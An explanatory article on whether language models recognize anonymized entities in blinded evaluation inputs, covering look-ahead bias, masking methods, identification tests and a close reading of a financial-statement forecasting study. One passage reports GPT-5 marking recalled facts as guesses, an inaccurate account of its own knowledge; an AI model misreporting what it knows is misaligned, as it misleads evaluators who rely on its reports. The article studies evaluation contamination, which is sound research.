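# Can language models re-identify the anonymized entities in evaluation inputs?

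## What a blinded evaluation input is, and why names are removed

A blinded input is a test item from which an evaluator has removed the names, dates and other details that point to a particular real company, patient or court case. Evaluators blind inputs when they want to test how well a language model reasons about a past situation, but suspect that it may instead recall the outcome. The practice is common in finance, where evaluators usually test forecasting skill on past data, and versions of it exist in medicine, law, biology and chemistry.

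The table below shows the balance sheet of an invented company, Tarrowby Tools, Inc. The middle column gives it as filed, in millions of dollars, and the right-hand column gives the blinded version.

| | As filed | Blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Tarrowby Tools, Inc. | Company_1 |
| Years | 2018 / 2019 | t−1 / t |
| Cash | 212 / 148 | 212 / 148 |
| Receivables | 334 / 361 | 334 / 361 |
| Inventory | 405 / 498 | 405 / 498 |
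| Plant and equipment | 849 / 873 | 849 / 873 |
| Total assets | 1,800 / 1,880 | 1,800 / 1,880 |
| Debt | 620 / 790 | 620 / 790 |
| Other liabilities | 430 / 440 | 430 / 440 |
| Equity | 750 / 650 | 750 / 650 |

The evaluator asks whether earnings will rise or fall in the following year. Researchers have run earnings tests on anonymous statements like this one. Cash is down, unsold stock is piling up and debt has grown by 170, so a competent analyst might answer "fall" using only the right-hand column. If a model does well over thousands of such statements, the evaluator would like to conclude that it can analyse accounts. But every figure in that column matches the filed one, and the year after t was 2020. A model that works out the date can use what it knows about 2020 and needs little analysis of the accounts. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the model can identify Company_1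 or year t, and whether doing so changes its answers.

### What a model knows, and until when

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. It picks up facts about companies as a by-product, from the words that often appear near their names. These facts are stored in the model's parameters, so researchers call them parametric knowledge. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an open model, OLMo, through its training and found that how often a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. The small model in *LMEnt* (2025) was also more accurate on facts whose entities had appeared together under their explicit names. Models therefore learn more about famous companies than obscure ones. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu,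 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled share prices better for prominent stocks and for recent years.

Testing a language model's forecasts on past events is difficult because its training text includes what happened next. In July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up by roughly 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and that next day's date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

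A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually publish one, but *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that the effective cutoff often differs drastically from the reported one and varies between sources within the same training data. The effective cutoff can be earlier or later than the reported one. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on dated American economic facts fell to chance after mid-2021 in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but the model's accuracy on the monthly financial questions in *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did not reach its low level until June 2026. Anthropic publishes two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025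 for all training data, so a "post-cutoff" test that starts in March 2025 may still contain things the model has seen.

Look-ahead bias occurs when a model judges a past situation using knowledge of what happened later. In ordinary statistics, the later information is in the data, as when fourth-quarter figures are included in a third-quarter forecast. A language model can have this bias even when its input contains no later information, because its training data may cover later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 newspaper article on housing. A model trained only on earlier text might label the article optimistic, while a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis might label it negative.

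The effect on a score can be large. The same researchers asked GPT-4o whether American GDP growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%, a threshold that about half of the quarters on record exceed, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time. That last figure is imprecise because it rests on a handful of quarters, but the drop indicates that the 98% did not reflect forecasting skill.

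That experiment suggests that asking the model to forget does not help much, and Qian and colleagues found the same with GPT-5. When they told it to answer as of a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only went from 76% to 75%. Evaluators can wait for events that no model has seen, though they then have only a short record to test on. They can also train models on text from before a fixed date, but the ones Qian and colleagues tried were small and scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. Masking, the general term for any procedure that produces a blinded input, avoids these drawbacks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Anonymization and Information Loss* that masking is popular in finance because it is fairly easy to do and lets researchers keep using the strongest models.

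A lesser reason to hide names is that a model may rate a bad announcement favorably because an admired company made it, even if the model has not memorized what happened afterward. Researchers call this the distraction effect.

### Recognition, recall and use

Memory spoils a blinded test only if the model recognizes the entity or the period, recalls the outcome, and lets the outcome shape its answer. Recognizing the period without the entity can be enough, as with Tarrowby and 2020.

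A made-up example shows how recognition, recall and the use of memory combine. Suppose a model recognizes 40% of the blinded companies, recalls the outcome for half of those, and answers from memory in half of the cases it recalls. It then answers 10% of all cases from memory. If those answers are always right and 55% of its other answers are right, its score is 59.5% instead of 55%. If any of the three rates were zero, there would be no gain.

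Real models fail at each point separately. Li and colleagues removed the need for recognition by giving models the company and the quarter and asking for the earnings per share. An answer counted as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. For results published before each model's knowledge began to fade, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 87% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B 21%. So even when Qwen was told the company, it usually could not recall the outcome.

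A model can also remember a result without using it in its answer. Sol's hit rate dropped to 31% for results published after its knowledge cutoff. Li and colleagues then had Sol forecast the same earnings from older accounts and company guidance. If Sol had been using remembered results, its forecasts should have worsened after the cutoff by more than those of an older control model. Sol's errors did grow, but so did the control's, and the difference between the two was not significant. With 50 companies, the test could have missed a modest effect. The result may also depend on the task. When four models, including Sol, sorted American stocks and funds by expected return, their average performance relative to the control fell sharply after their knowledge cutoffs.

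Gao and colleagues build the distinction into their mathematics. They treat a forecast as an honest estimate plus a contamination term, and the size of that term is a product:

contamination = γ × L

L is the strength of the model's memory for a given company and date, and γ is how much the model tends to use that memory when it forecasts. L is estimated by asking the model questions like the Kodak one and adding the probabilities it gives to "up" and "down", leaving out "unknown". γ is above zero if forecasts predict the real outcome better where L is high. When Llama-3.3-70B read news headlines with the company names left in, a one-standard-deviation rise in L strengthened the link between its forecast and the next-day return by about a third. This pattern disappeared for dates after the training cutoff.

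A model's answer sometimes shows that it used memorized knowledge. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave a Claude model a table of 100 genes in colorectal cancer and asked it to rank drug targets using only the data supplied. When gene names were visible, the model ranked KRAS first and cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which had no basis in the table. When the same row was labeled Gene_088, the model ranked it fifth.

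More often, a model's output gives no sign that it has recognized an entity. Qian and colleagues let models mark each answer as known or guessed. GPT-5 marked 38% of the facts as known. It answered 61% of the rest correctly, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. For example, it marked Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as a guess but picked the correct figure, $55.51. The study tested recall of facts rather than recognition of entities, but there is little reason to expect models to report recognition more accurately. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained a simple linear model on the hidden states of open models, which are the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. The linear model estimated company figures such as total assets better than the open models' own written answers did. A model's answer can therefore depend on who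 Company_1 is even if the model never writes the name.

### Forms of masking

Suppose the Tarrowby filing also contains this sentence: "In 2019 Tarrowby Tools of Toledo borrowed $170 million to buy a rival maker of chainsaws." Evaluators have several ways to blind it.

| Form | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "Borrowed $170 million to buy a rival maker of chainsaws." |
| Placeholder labels | "In 2019 Company_1 of City_1 borrowed $170 million to buy a rival maker of chainsaws." |
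| Relative dates | "In year t Tarrowby Tools of Toledo borrowed $170 million…" |
| Rounding or rescaling | "…borrowed about $200 million…", or "…borrowed 9% of its total assets…" |
| Swapping | "In 2016 Ostrey Pumps of Dayton borrowed $95 million to buy a rival maker of valves." |
| Paraphrase | "The company took on debt to pay for an acquisition." |
| Entity neutering | "The company borrowed number_a to buy a competitor", once a checking model can no longer name the company |

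In entity neutering, one language model removes the identifying text and another tries to name the company from what remains. Swapping, the method in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025), replaces revealing details with similar ones from a different document, so that a model reading Boeing's 2018 filing has less to connect with the later 737 MAX scandal.

Evaluators often anonymize inputs but leave in details that might identify the entity. The trading test in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) replaces Tesla with [company 1] and TSLA with [ticker 1], but the prompt still includes the date and a summary of the stock's recent returns and its range over the past year. A model that has memorized past prices could try to match these details to the company.

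A mask may work only when combined with another. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested models on chemistry data they had clearly memorized, and suppressed recall only by both hiding the name of the measured property and inverting and rescaling its values. Hiding the name alone gave no protection. Transforming the values alone stopped only the weaker models, because the stronger ones worked out the transformation from a few examples as long as they could see the property's name.

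Heavier masking can remove information needed to interpret the text. Wu and colleagues imagine that a retailer close to bankruptcy and a very profitable technology firm each announce 10,000 layoffs. The news is ominous for the retailer but may signal discipline at the technology firm. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and any analyst would struggle to tell them apart.

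### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a name, ticker, home address or social security number, points to one entity by itself. An indirect identifier does not, but it narrows the candidates when combined with others. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of text-anonymization tools, repeats the classic example that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

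Companies can also be identified by details other than their names. Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin replaced company names in news headlines for *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) and noticed that related information in a headline can be as revealing as the name. Cuccarese points out that market value and sector are enough to identify most of the largest American companies, and asks analysts to list such leaks in advance and then rescale, group or drop the columns that contain them. A leak slips easily into his own example. He warns that a 42% mutation frequency in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS, but the model's comment on the blinded Gene_088 cites a mutation frequency of 42.1%, so the gene's fifth-place ranking may not have been blind. The Tarrowby balance sheet omits the name and the years, but total assets of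 exactly 1,800 and then 1,880 probably fit very few filings.

### A precedent from 2015

The practice of replacing names with codes is older than today's models. In 2015, Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues turned CNN and Daily Mail stories into more than a million reading exercises, each pairing a story with a summary point that had a gap in it. They noticed that a system could fill many of the gaps without reading the story. For example, given a headline about a bra that helps to beat breast X, a system can predict "cancer" from word statistics alone. They therefore replaced the names in each story with codes and shuffled the codes, so that a system could only learn who had done what from the story.

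Replacing names with codes did not make the task require deep comprehension. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, built fairly simple systems that answered 73.6% of the CNN questions and 76.6% of the Daily Mail ones, close to what they believed was the highest achievable accuracy. The codes only had to stop systems from guessing answers from word patterns learned from news text. Masking is harder now because a current model may have read the story itself in training, along with later coverage of it.

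### Privacy is a different question

Most work on re-identification, the correct linking of a blinded text to the real person or company behind it, comes from privacy research. Privacy researchers study whether an attacker can find a particular person using any available help, including AI agents that search the web. Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if the attacker recovers a direct identifier, or enough indirect ones that fewer than five people are likely to share them. Even a low success rate is bad because each success harms someone.

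Unlike a privacy researcher, an evaluator is concerned only with the model taking the test, which usually has no search tool and no instruction to identify anyone. If the model recognizes 2% of the companies, the average score will barely change. Even a correct identification does no damage if the model has no idea what happened to the company next. But a vague sense that the accounts belong to an airline in early 2020 could determine the forecast, even though it would barely count as re-identification. Results from privacy research therefore need to be applied to evaluations with some care. For example, the people in RAT-Bench are synthetic, so a model can infer who they are but cannot remember what happened to them.

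## What a failed identification test can and cannot prove

The most direct way to check a mask is an identification test, in which the evaluator gives the model a blinded input and asks it to name the entity or the date. If the model correctly answers "Tarrowby Tools, 2019", the mask did not hide the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that if the model answers wrongly or gives up, this does not show that the mask works. Their argument starts from a definition of a working mask.

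### When a mask is valid

Let t be the date of the question, such as the day Tarrowby filed its accounts. Let θ be the parameters of the real model, whose training text runs past t, and let θₜ be the parameters that the same training procedure would have produced from text available at t. Write δ(θ, Q) for the answer that a model with parameters θ gives to question Q. The evaluator wants to know δ(θₜ, Q), the forecast without hindsight, but can observe only δ(θ, Q) because nobody has the model with parameters θₜ.

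A task is future-invariant if both models would give the same answer:

δ(θₜ, Q) = δ(θ, Q)

Copying a revenue figure out of a filing is probably future-invariant, since later events do not change the number on the page. But a model listing the risks mentioned in an earnings call may pick out different ones if it knows which risks came true.

Masking turns Q into a blinded question, Q_mask. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call the mask valid if it meets two conditions:

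1. **Future-invariance:** δ(θₜ, Q_mask) = δ(θ, Q_mask).
2. **Detectable skill:** the model's accuracy on blinded past cases is above a baseline such as guessing.

The second condition is there because a model may score poorly on blinded inputs either because it can't do the task or because the mask removed information that anyone would need to do it. Masking can remove useful information. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini estimate the risk of a credit downgrade from earnings calls held after its knowledge cutoff, when it could not have remembered the outcome. Its estimates still predicted downgrades less well from masked transcripts than from the originals.

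Even a valid mask can change the question, because the forecast for an unnamed toolmaker with rising debt may differ from the one a model without hindsight would have made if told the company was Tarrowby. If the two forecasts agree, the evaluator has recovered the original one. Otherwise, a good score still demonstrates a capability, but only on blinded cases.

### Why success and failure weigh differently

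Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a correct identification proves that the first condition fails, but an incorrect one does not prove that it holds. An identification test tries one way of retrieving what the model remembers, and another prompt might succeed. A model that cannot name the company may also still recognize the industry, the year or the state of the economy, any of which could let knowledge of later events affect its answer. For the same reason, they say, an evaluator cannot solve the problem by discarding the items that the model identifies and scoring the rest.

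Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four models the designs of 675 cancer trials without their titles, registry numbers or enrollment figures, and asked for the registry number. The number has eight digits, so a correct answer is very unlikely to be luck. Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. For 178 of the trials, no model gave the correct number.

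GPT-5.5 may remember something about a trial even when it cannot name it. Fezzi also had the models forecast which trials would run to completion, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. GPT-5.5 scored 0.768 on the 178 trials it failed to name, and 0.647 on 136 other trials whose final status entered the registry after its training ended. Memory of the unnamed trials could explain the gap, but the later trials also differ in kind and may be harder to forecast.

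Finding no mention of events after the forecast date in the model's reasoning does not rule out leaked knowledge either, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) acknowledges.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove a stronger result about instructions such as "use only data before 2010". The model's answer under such an instruction doesn't rule out any possible answer it could have given without hindsight. The proof describes two worlds in which the real model has the same parameters and answers "fall". In one world, a model trained only on earlier text would also have answered "fall", and in the other it would have answered "rise". Nobody can observe the model trained only on earlier text, so the real model's output can't be used to determine which world is real. Economists call the answer without hindsight non-identified, meaning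 that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

The proof is valid, but we can learn little from it about any particular test. It doesn't depend on the premise that the model has memorized anything, so it applies equally to a company whose results were never in the training data. It works because it places no restriction on how the missing model relates to the real one. Without any such restriction, nobody could learn anything about what any model would have done with different training. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reason less strictly about their data. They reasonably treat implausibly high accuracy as evidence, though not proof, that instructions to forget usually fail.

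*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves a similar result about scores. Suppose a model's average squared error on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without leaked knowledge, its error could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1, so leakage may have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions does not narrow that range, but one piece of outside information can. If the evaluator knows the cutoff, and the model's skill without leakage changes only gradually over time, a sudden jump in error at the cutoff measures the leakage there. The evaluator can also compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the test period. Zhang and Stadie planted leaked outcomes in one of two otherwise similar models, and their methods detected leakage in that model and none in the other.

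Both methods rest on assumptions that could be wrong, but an evaluator can check some of their consequences. Wu and colleagues compared predictions of credit downgrades before and after the cutoff. Neither the masked nor the unmasked scores predicted significantly better before it, which is some evidence that memory was not driving them. Gao and colleagues' test of whether forecasts are better where the model's memory is stronger can also count for or against a result. When Llama-3.3-70B forecast companies' capital spending from earnings calls, a one-standard-deviation rise in memory strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 12%, and the effect lost significance after the cutoff. That is a reason to distrust the earlier forecasts, though it is not proof against them.

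A failed identification test is evidence against a leak, and it is stronger evidence if the test would usually catch one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a mask is equally likely to leak badly or to hold. If the test would expose a bad leak 80% of the time, failing to name anyone lowers the probability of a bad leak from 50% to about 17%. If the test would expose a bad leak only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%.

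A correct identification proves that the mask failed to hide the entity, but not that this affected the score. Future-invariance is a condition on the model's answers, whereas an identification test measures recognition. GPT-4o named the company behind 29% of the masked batches of headlines that Lopez-Lira and colleagues drew from after its cutoff, even though it could not have memorized share prices from that period. They acknowledge in their appendix that knowing the company might not change the answer when a pattern is stable over time, such as the market's reaction to earnings surprises.

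Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, found a case where recognition may have done no harm. They tested models that read company news and output probabilities. One model, d1-ultra, picked the right company out of four for 74% of the masked items. Giving it the real names did not improve its return forecasts.

### Why removing a name rarely removes an identity

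Each bit of identifying information halves the number of candidates, so picking one candidate out of N takes log₂ N bits. A real earnings test on anonymous statements had a pool of 150,678 firm-years, where a firm-year is one company's accounts for one year. Picking out a single firm-year from that pool takes about 17.2 bits.

A detail that a fraction p of the candidates share supplies log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer details supply more. The digital-rights group EFF found that the User Agent string, a line of text that describes a user's web browser, carries about 10.5 bits on average, which means that only about one in 1,500 other internet users shares a given string. Bits from independent details add up. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that an American's zip code, sex and date of birth together supply 29.7 bits. Singling out one person in the country takes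 fewer than 29. However, the sum assumes that the details are independent, which is not quite true, and the combination singles out the 87% of Americans mentioned earlier.

Tarrowby's blinded balance sheet shows cash of 148, receivables of 361 and inventory of 498. The first digits mostly reflect the company's size, so this estimate uses only the last two digits of each figure. Those are spread almost evenly over 100 values, whatever the company's size, so each pair supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information. Three pairs supply 19.9 bits, which is more than enough to single out one statement in a pool of 150,678. About one statement in a million would match all three pairs by chance, so a pool of that size would contain 0.15 false matches on average.

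Rounding every figure to the nearest hundred removes those digits, but ratios can supply identifying information instead. If a ratio such as inventory to total assets were equally likely to take any of 30 whole percentages, it would supply 4.9 bits, and four unrelated ratios would again be enough. Real ratios are related, so it would take more than four.

An input can contain enough bits to identify an entity even if no one can use them. Statisticians who protect business surveys have long made this point. According to *Measuring the disclosure protection of micro aggregated business microdata*, an intruder needs outside knowledge of the companies that covers some of the same variables as the protected file. If the two match poorly, even detailed records can be fairly safe. *Disclosure Risk for Firms in Combined Firm-Datasets* (2025) describes an attempt to match an anonymized file from a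 German survey of firms with a company database and web data, which found only a small disclosure risk.

A language model with no search tool can draw only on the outside knowledge stored in its parameters. Tarrowby's figures identify the company only to a model that has stored them and can recall the name from them. The input almost always contains enough information to identify the entity, so the limit is usually what the model has stored and can retrieve. Exact figures aren't always needed, since GPT-4o recognized an Ethan Allen earnings call after masking had removed every number.

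This limit varies by model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that memorized knowledge grows roughly with the logarithm of a model's size, so larger models carry more risk. An evaluator who has tested a mask on one model has to test it again on a newer one.

### How much recognition can add to a score

A simple formula connects recognition to the score. Let r be the share of items that the model recognizes, m its accuracy on those items and s its accuracy on the rest. Then

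observed accuracy = r × m + (1 − r) × s

Suppose a model predicts the direction of earnings correctly for 620 of 1,000 blinded statements, where guessing would get 500. In an identification test, it names 200 of the companies (r = 0.2), and it had predicted 180 of those correctly (m = 0.9). It predicted 440 of the other 800 correctly (s = 0.55). If it would also have scored 55% on the recognized companies without its memory of them, recognition added 7 of the 12 percentage points by which it beat guessing.

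An evaluator who knows only r can assume the worst case, that the model answered every recognized item correctly. In the example, this makes s 52.5%. For recognition to explain the whole result, with m at 100% and s at 50%, r would have to be 24%, only slightly more than the 20% measured in the test. An r of 2% adds at most one percentage point if the model would have got half of the recognized items right anyway.

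An identification test gives only a minimum for r, and the formula ignores partial recognition because it treats every item as either recognized or not. Suppose the model cannot name the other 800 companies but can detect that the accounts of half of them come from just before the 2020 recession. If that raises its accuracy on those 400 from 50% to 60% and it guesses on the remaining 400, it scores 55% on the 800. The evaluator would see the same 55% as before and might attribute it to skill at reading accounts.

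Partial memory matters even more when the model gives probabilities. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, the model would give a 60% chance to an event that did happen. The squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, cuts the error by 75%, to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie derive the general rule that if memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the squared error falls by a fraction w(2 − w). A w of 0.3 therefore cuts the error by 51%.

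Memory can also lower a score when it is wrong. In Fezzi's test, 30% of the trials that Claude Opus 5.5 recalled as terminated had been completed, and for DeepSeek's model the figure was 53%. The formula also does not account for differences between famous and obscure entities. If large companies have steadier earnings, a model might predict those earnings better without any memory of the companies, and a high m would overstate the effect of recognition.

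### What a good identification test reports

A hit rate means little without the right chance rate, which is often higher than it first appears. In the study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o named the company behind 7.5% of single masked headlines about the largest American companies. A random pick would have been right 1.4% of the time, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. GPT-4o also assigned 62% of the items about consumer companies to the right one of five industries, against a chance rate of 20%. It was right between 6% and 21% of the time in the other four industries, and about 25% of the time overall. Most of its apparent success with consumer companies probably came from answering "consumer" too often.

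Dehkordi and colleagues showed each model 400 masked items, each with four candidate companies from the same sector and size group. If the alternatives had been chosen at random, a guesser who knew only how much news each company gets would have scored 36%, because the true company always has news. To reduce this advantage, they picked alternatives with similar amounts of news, which lowered the baseline to 28%. The commercial models scored between 62% and 74%, well above both this baseline and the 40% limit they had set in advance.

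The number of guesses also changes what a result means. A model guessing at random among 500 equally likely companies will be right 0.2% of the time with one guess and 2% of the time with ten. A short list of candidates can reveal a faint association that an open question would miss, but a correct answer to an open question is stronger evidence of memory. Asking the model whether it recognizes the case can't replace either test. Fezzi's four models claimed to recognize between 89% and 99% of the trials but could name far fewer.

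A failure is informative only if the same test can succeed, so the evaluator needs a positive control, such as unmasked items or famous ones that the model surely knows. Lopez-Lira and colleagues ran one for dates, in which GPT-4o saw batches of headlines with the company names left in. It gave the right month and year for 77% of the batches from before its cutoff. With the names masked, it got even the year right for only 20%. The control did not test memory alone, because the model also dated 58% of the unmasked batches from after the cutoff, perhaps from clues in the headlines.

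Evaluators should also report results separately for prominent and obscure entities. GPT-4o identified large companies from their masked earnings calls about twice as often as small ones, so an average over both would understate the risk for a test built on well-known companies. Each group needs enough items, because a model that identifies none of 50 small companies could still have a true hit rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

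## Identification tests on financial figures and structured profiles

An evaluator can anonymize a table of figures more thoroughly than a text, because a table has no sentences that reveal the industry or current events. Researchers have run identification tests on company accounts, share prices and the careers of startup founders. Without web search, models named few of the entities in each test. Whether those few matter depends on how often a guess would have been right and how many correct answers the main score is based on.

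### Company accounts without names or years

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, whether a company's earnings would rise or fall the following year. Their data covered 15,401 companies between 1968 and 2021, and the earlier calculation of identifying bits used its 150,678 firm-years as the pool. Each input contained two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements in a standard layout. As with Tarrowby, labels such as t and t−1 replaced the years. The prompt had the model follow a human analyst's steps of noting the main changes, computing and interpreting financial ratios, and then making a prediction.

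GPT-4 Turbo was right 60.31% of the time. Always answering "increase" would have scored 55.5%, the share of cases in which earnings rose. A neural network that Kim and colleagues trained for the task scored 60.45%. On a subset of 39,533 firm-years with human forecasts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.35%, while professional analysts scored 52.71% with forecasts made within a month of the previous results. The analysts are a weak baseline, since always answering "increase" would have scored 56.3% on that subset.

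To check whether the model could identify the companies, Kim and colleagues gave it 10,000 randomly chosen statements and asked for the ten most likely company names and the most likely year. They required an answer even when the model had no basis for one. The ten names included the right company for about seven statements (0.07%).

The model did about as well as chance, although Kim and colleagues describe this result as worse than random guessing. Ten different names drawn at random from 15,401 would include the right one 0.065% of the time, or 6.5 times in 10,000. A guesser who knew which companies were present in all 54 years could score 0.36% by always naming ten of them, because each appears in the pool 54 times.

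The seven hits may not involve any recognition. GPT-4 Turbo gave almost the same ten names every time, including Tesla, Facebook and Amazon, so it would be right whenever one of those companies came up. Kim and colleagues do not say which companies the model identified correctly. Tesla, Facebook and Amazon filed about 47 sets of annual accounts between their stock-market listings and 2021, and a random sample of 10,000 from the pool would contain about three of those. The rest of the hits could easily come from the other seven names. An evaluator could test whether the model recognizes Amazon by checking whether it names Amazon more often when given Amazon's accounts than when given another company's.

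If recognition is this rare, it cannot have raised the score by much. Even if the model answered every recognized statement correctly, its accuracy on the rest would be 60.28%. For recognition to raise a model's accuracy from 55.5% to 60.31%, the model would have to recognize about 11% of the statements, roughly 150 times the measured rate, and recall all their outcomes correctly.

It is less clear whether the test could have detected recognition. Kim and colleagues did not report a positive control. To save money, they also left the analyst's steps out of the 10,000-item test, although the forecasts depend heavily on those steps. Without them, the model scored only 52.33% on the subset with human forecasts.

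They therefore repeated the identification test with the analyst's steps on 500 statements, and report that the model named 0.09% of the companies and 1.01% of the years. The first figure is puzzling, because one correct company in 500 would be 0.2%. Even if the model named none, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, the model's accuracy on unrecognized companies would be about 60%, so the small sample does not change the conclusion about companies the model could name.

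### Recognizing the year

A model that cannot name a company might still benefit from knowing what year its accounts are from. GPT-4 Turbo gave the right year for 2.95% of the 10,000 statements. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues calculate that someone who gave the same mix of answers without looking at the accounts would be right 3.3% of the time, so the accounts did not help the model guess the year. The model did better than the 1.85% expected from picking one of the 54 years at random because it answered 2020 or 2021 for 96% of the statements, and recent years are more common in the data.

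If the model had been using knowledge of the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic, its earnings forecasts should also have been unusually accurate around those dates. Instead, its accuracy fell to 51.1% for 2008, 48.9% for 2009 and 50.3% for 2020. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had little ability to infer which year the data came from.

Low accuracy alone does not show that GPT-4 Turbo lacked hindsight, because crises make earnings harder to predict and a little hindsight might have prevented an even worse result. The neural network is a useful comparison because it learned only from the five years before each forecast and so had no hindsight. In Kim and colleagues' yearly figures, GPT-4 Turbo leads the network by about 0.9 percentage points on average, but it led by only 0.4 points in 2008, 0.3 in 2009 and 0.5 in 2020. Its lead was also below average in 2007 and 2019,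 the relevant years if the year labels refer to the accounts rather than the earnings that followed. A model with knowledge of the crises should have had a larger lead in those years.

The yearly figures also conflict with the overall ones. GPT-4 Turbo is ahead of the network in each of the 54 years but slightly behind overall, at 60.31% against 60.45%, which is impossible if both sets of figures cover the same statements. All of these numbers come from the November 2024 version of the paper, and Nikolaev withdrew a newer version in February 2025. The withdrawal is a reason not to rely on small differences between the numbers, though it does not show that any particular number is wrong.

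### Accounts from after the training data

The paper's strongest evidence comes from forecasting earnings published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it does not depend on whether the model can name anything. Kim and colleagues used accounts for fiscal 2022 to forecast earnings for fiscal 2023, which companies published in early 2024. OpenAI gave April 2023 as GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge cutoff at the time. The model was right 58.96% of the time, compared with 59.10% for the neural network and 53.06% for analysts. It had averaged 58.01% over the previous ten years, so there is no sign of a drop.

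OpenAI later listed a cutoff of December 2023 for the newest version of the model, so its training data could have included some quarterly results from 2023. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with an older version whose cutoff was definitely April 2023 and found similar accuracy. The main limit of the test is that it covers only one year. The model's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 61% over the preceding decade, so a drop of two or three points from missing memory might be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

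The pattern across companies also counts against memory, though less clearly. GPT-4 Turbo did better relative to the neural network on small companies, whereas a model that relied on memory should beat the network mainly on large ones, which it knows best. When company size fell by one standard deviation, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy dropped by 3.4 percentage points and the network's by 5.5. Compared with human analysts, however, GPT-4 Turbo did relatively better on large companies, as it would if it relied on memory.

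Kim and colleagues make a good case that GPT-4 Turbo did not forecast earnings by recognizing companies. This may not hold for current models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually recalled past earnings when Li and colleagues named the company and the quarter. Anonymized accounts may keep such a model from forecasting from memory only if it cannot tell which company they belong to.

### Changing the figures

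Bradford Levy, an accounting researcher, is more skeptical. In *Caution Ahead* (2024), he argues that much of the apparent superiority of AI models in accounting and finance comes from artifacts of the models and has no sound economic basis. He finds that language models reason poorly about numbers, and that commercial models have a significant look-ahead bias that may account for a considerable share of their predictive power.

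Both findings are relevant to the earnings test. It is less obvious how a model that is poor at arithmetic could match a specialized neural network by analyzing accounts. Kim and colleagues answer that the model draws useful conclusions from ratios and trends. Another network, which they trained on GPT-4 Turbo's commentary about each company, predicted the direction of earnings with 59% accuracy, so the commentary does contain predictive information. But the source of that information is unclear, since a model with a vague sense of the year might write a gloomier commentary.

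Evaluators can try to separate memory from analysis by perturbing the figures, so that they no longer match anything in the training data, and checking whether accuracy falls. But a perturbation can also destroy the evidence that analysis relies on. Tarrowby's receivables rose from 334 to 361. Adding random noise of up to 5% to each figure could change them to 351 and 343, which turns the rise into a fall. Independent noise also stops the balance sheet from balancing. A drop in accuracy after such a change would be weak evidence that the model had relied on memory.

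Multiplying every figure by the same number is a gentler change. If the factor is 1.37, Tarrowby's inventory rises from 555 to 682 instead of from 405 to 498. The increase is still 23%, and every ratio stays the same, but a model that has memorized the filing can no longer match the digits. If accuracy fell sharply after this change, the model's forecasts must have depended on the exact figures in some way.

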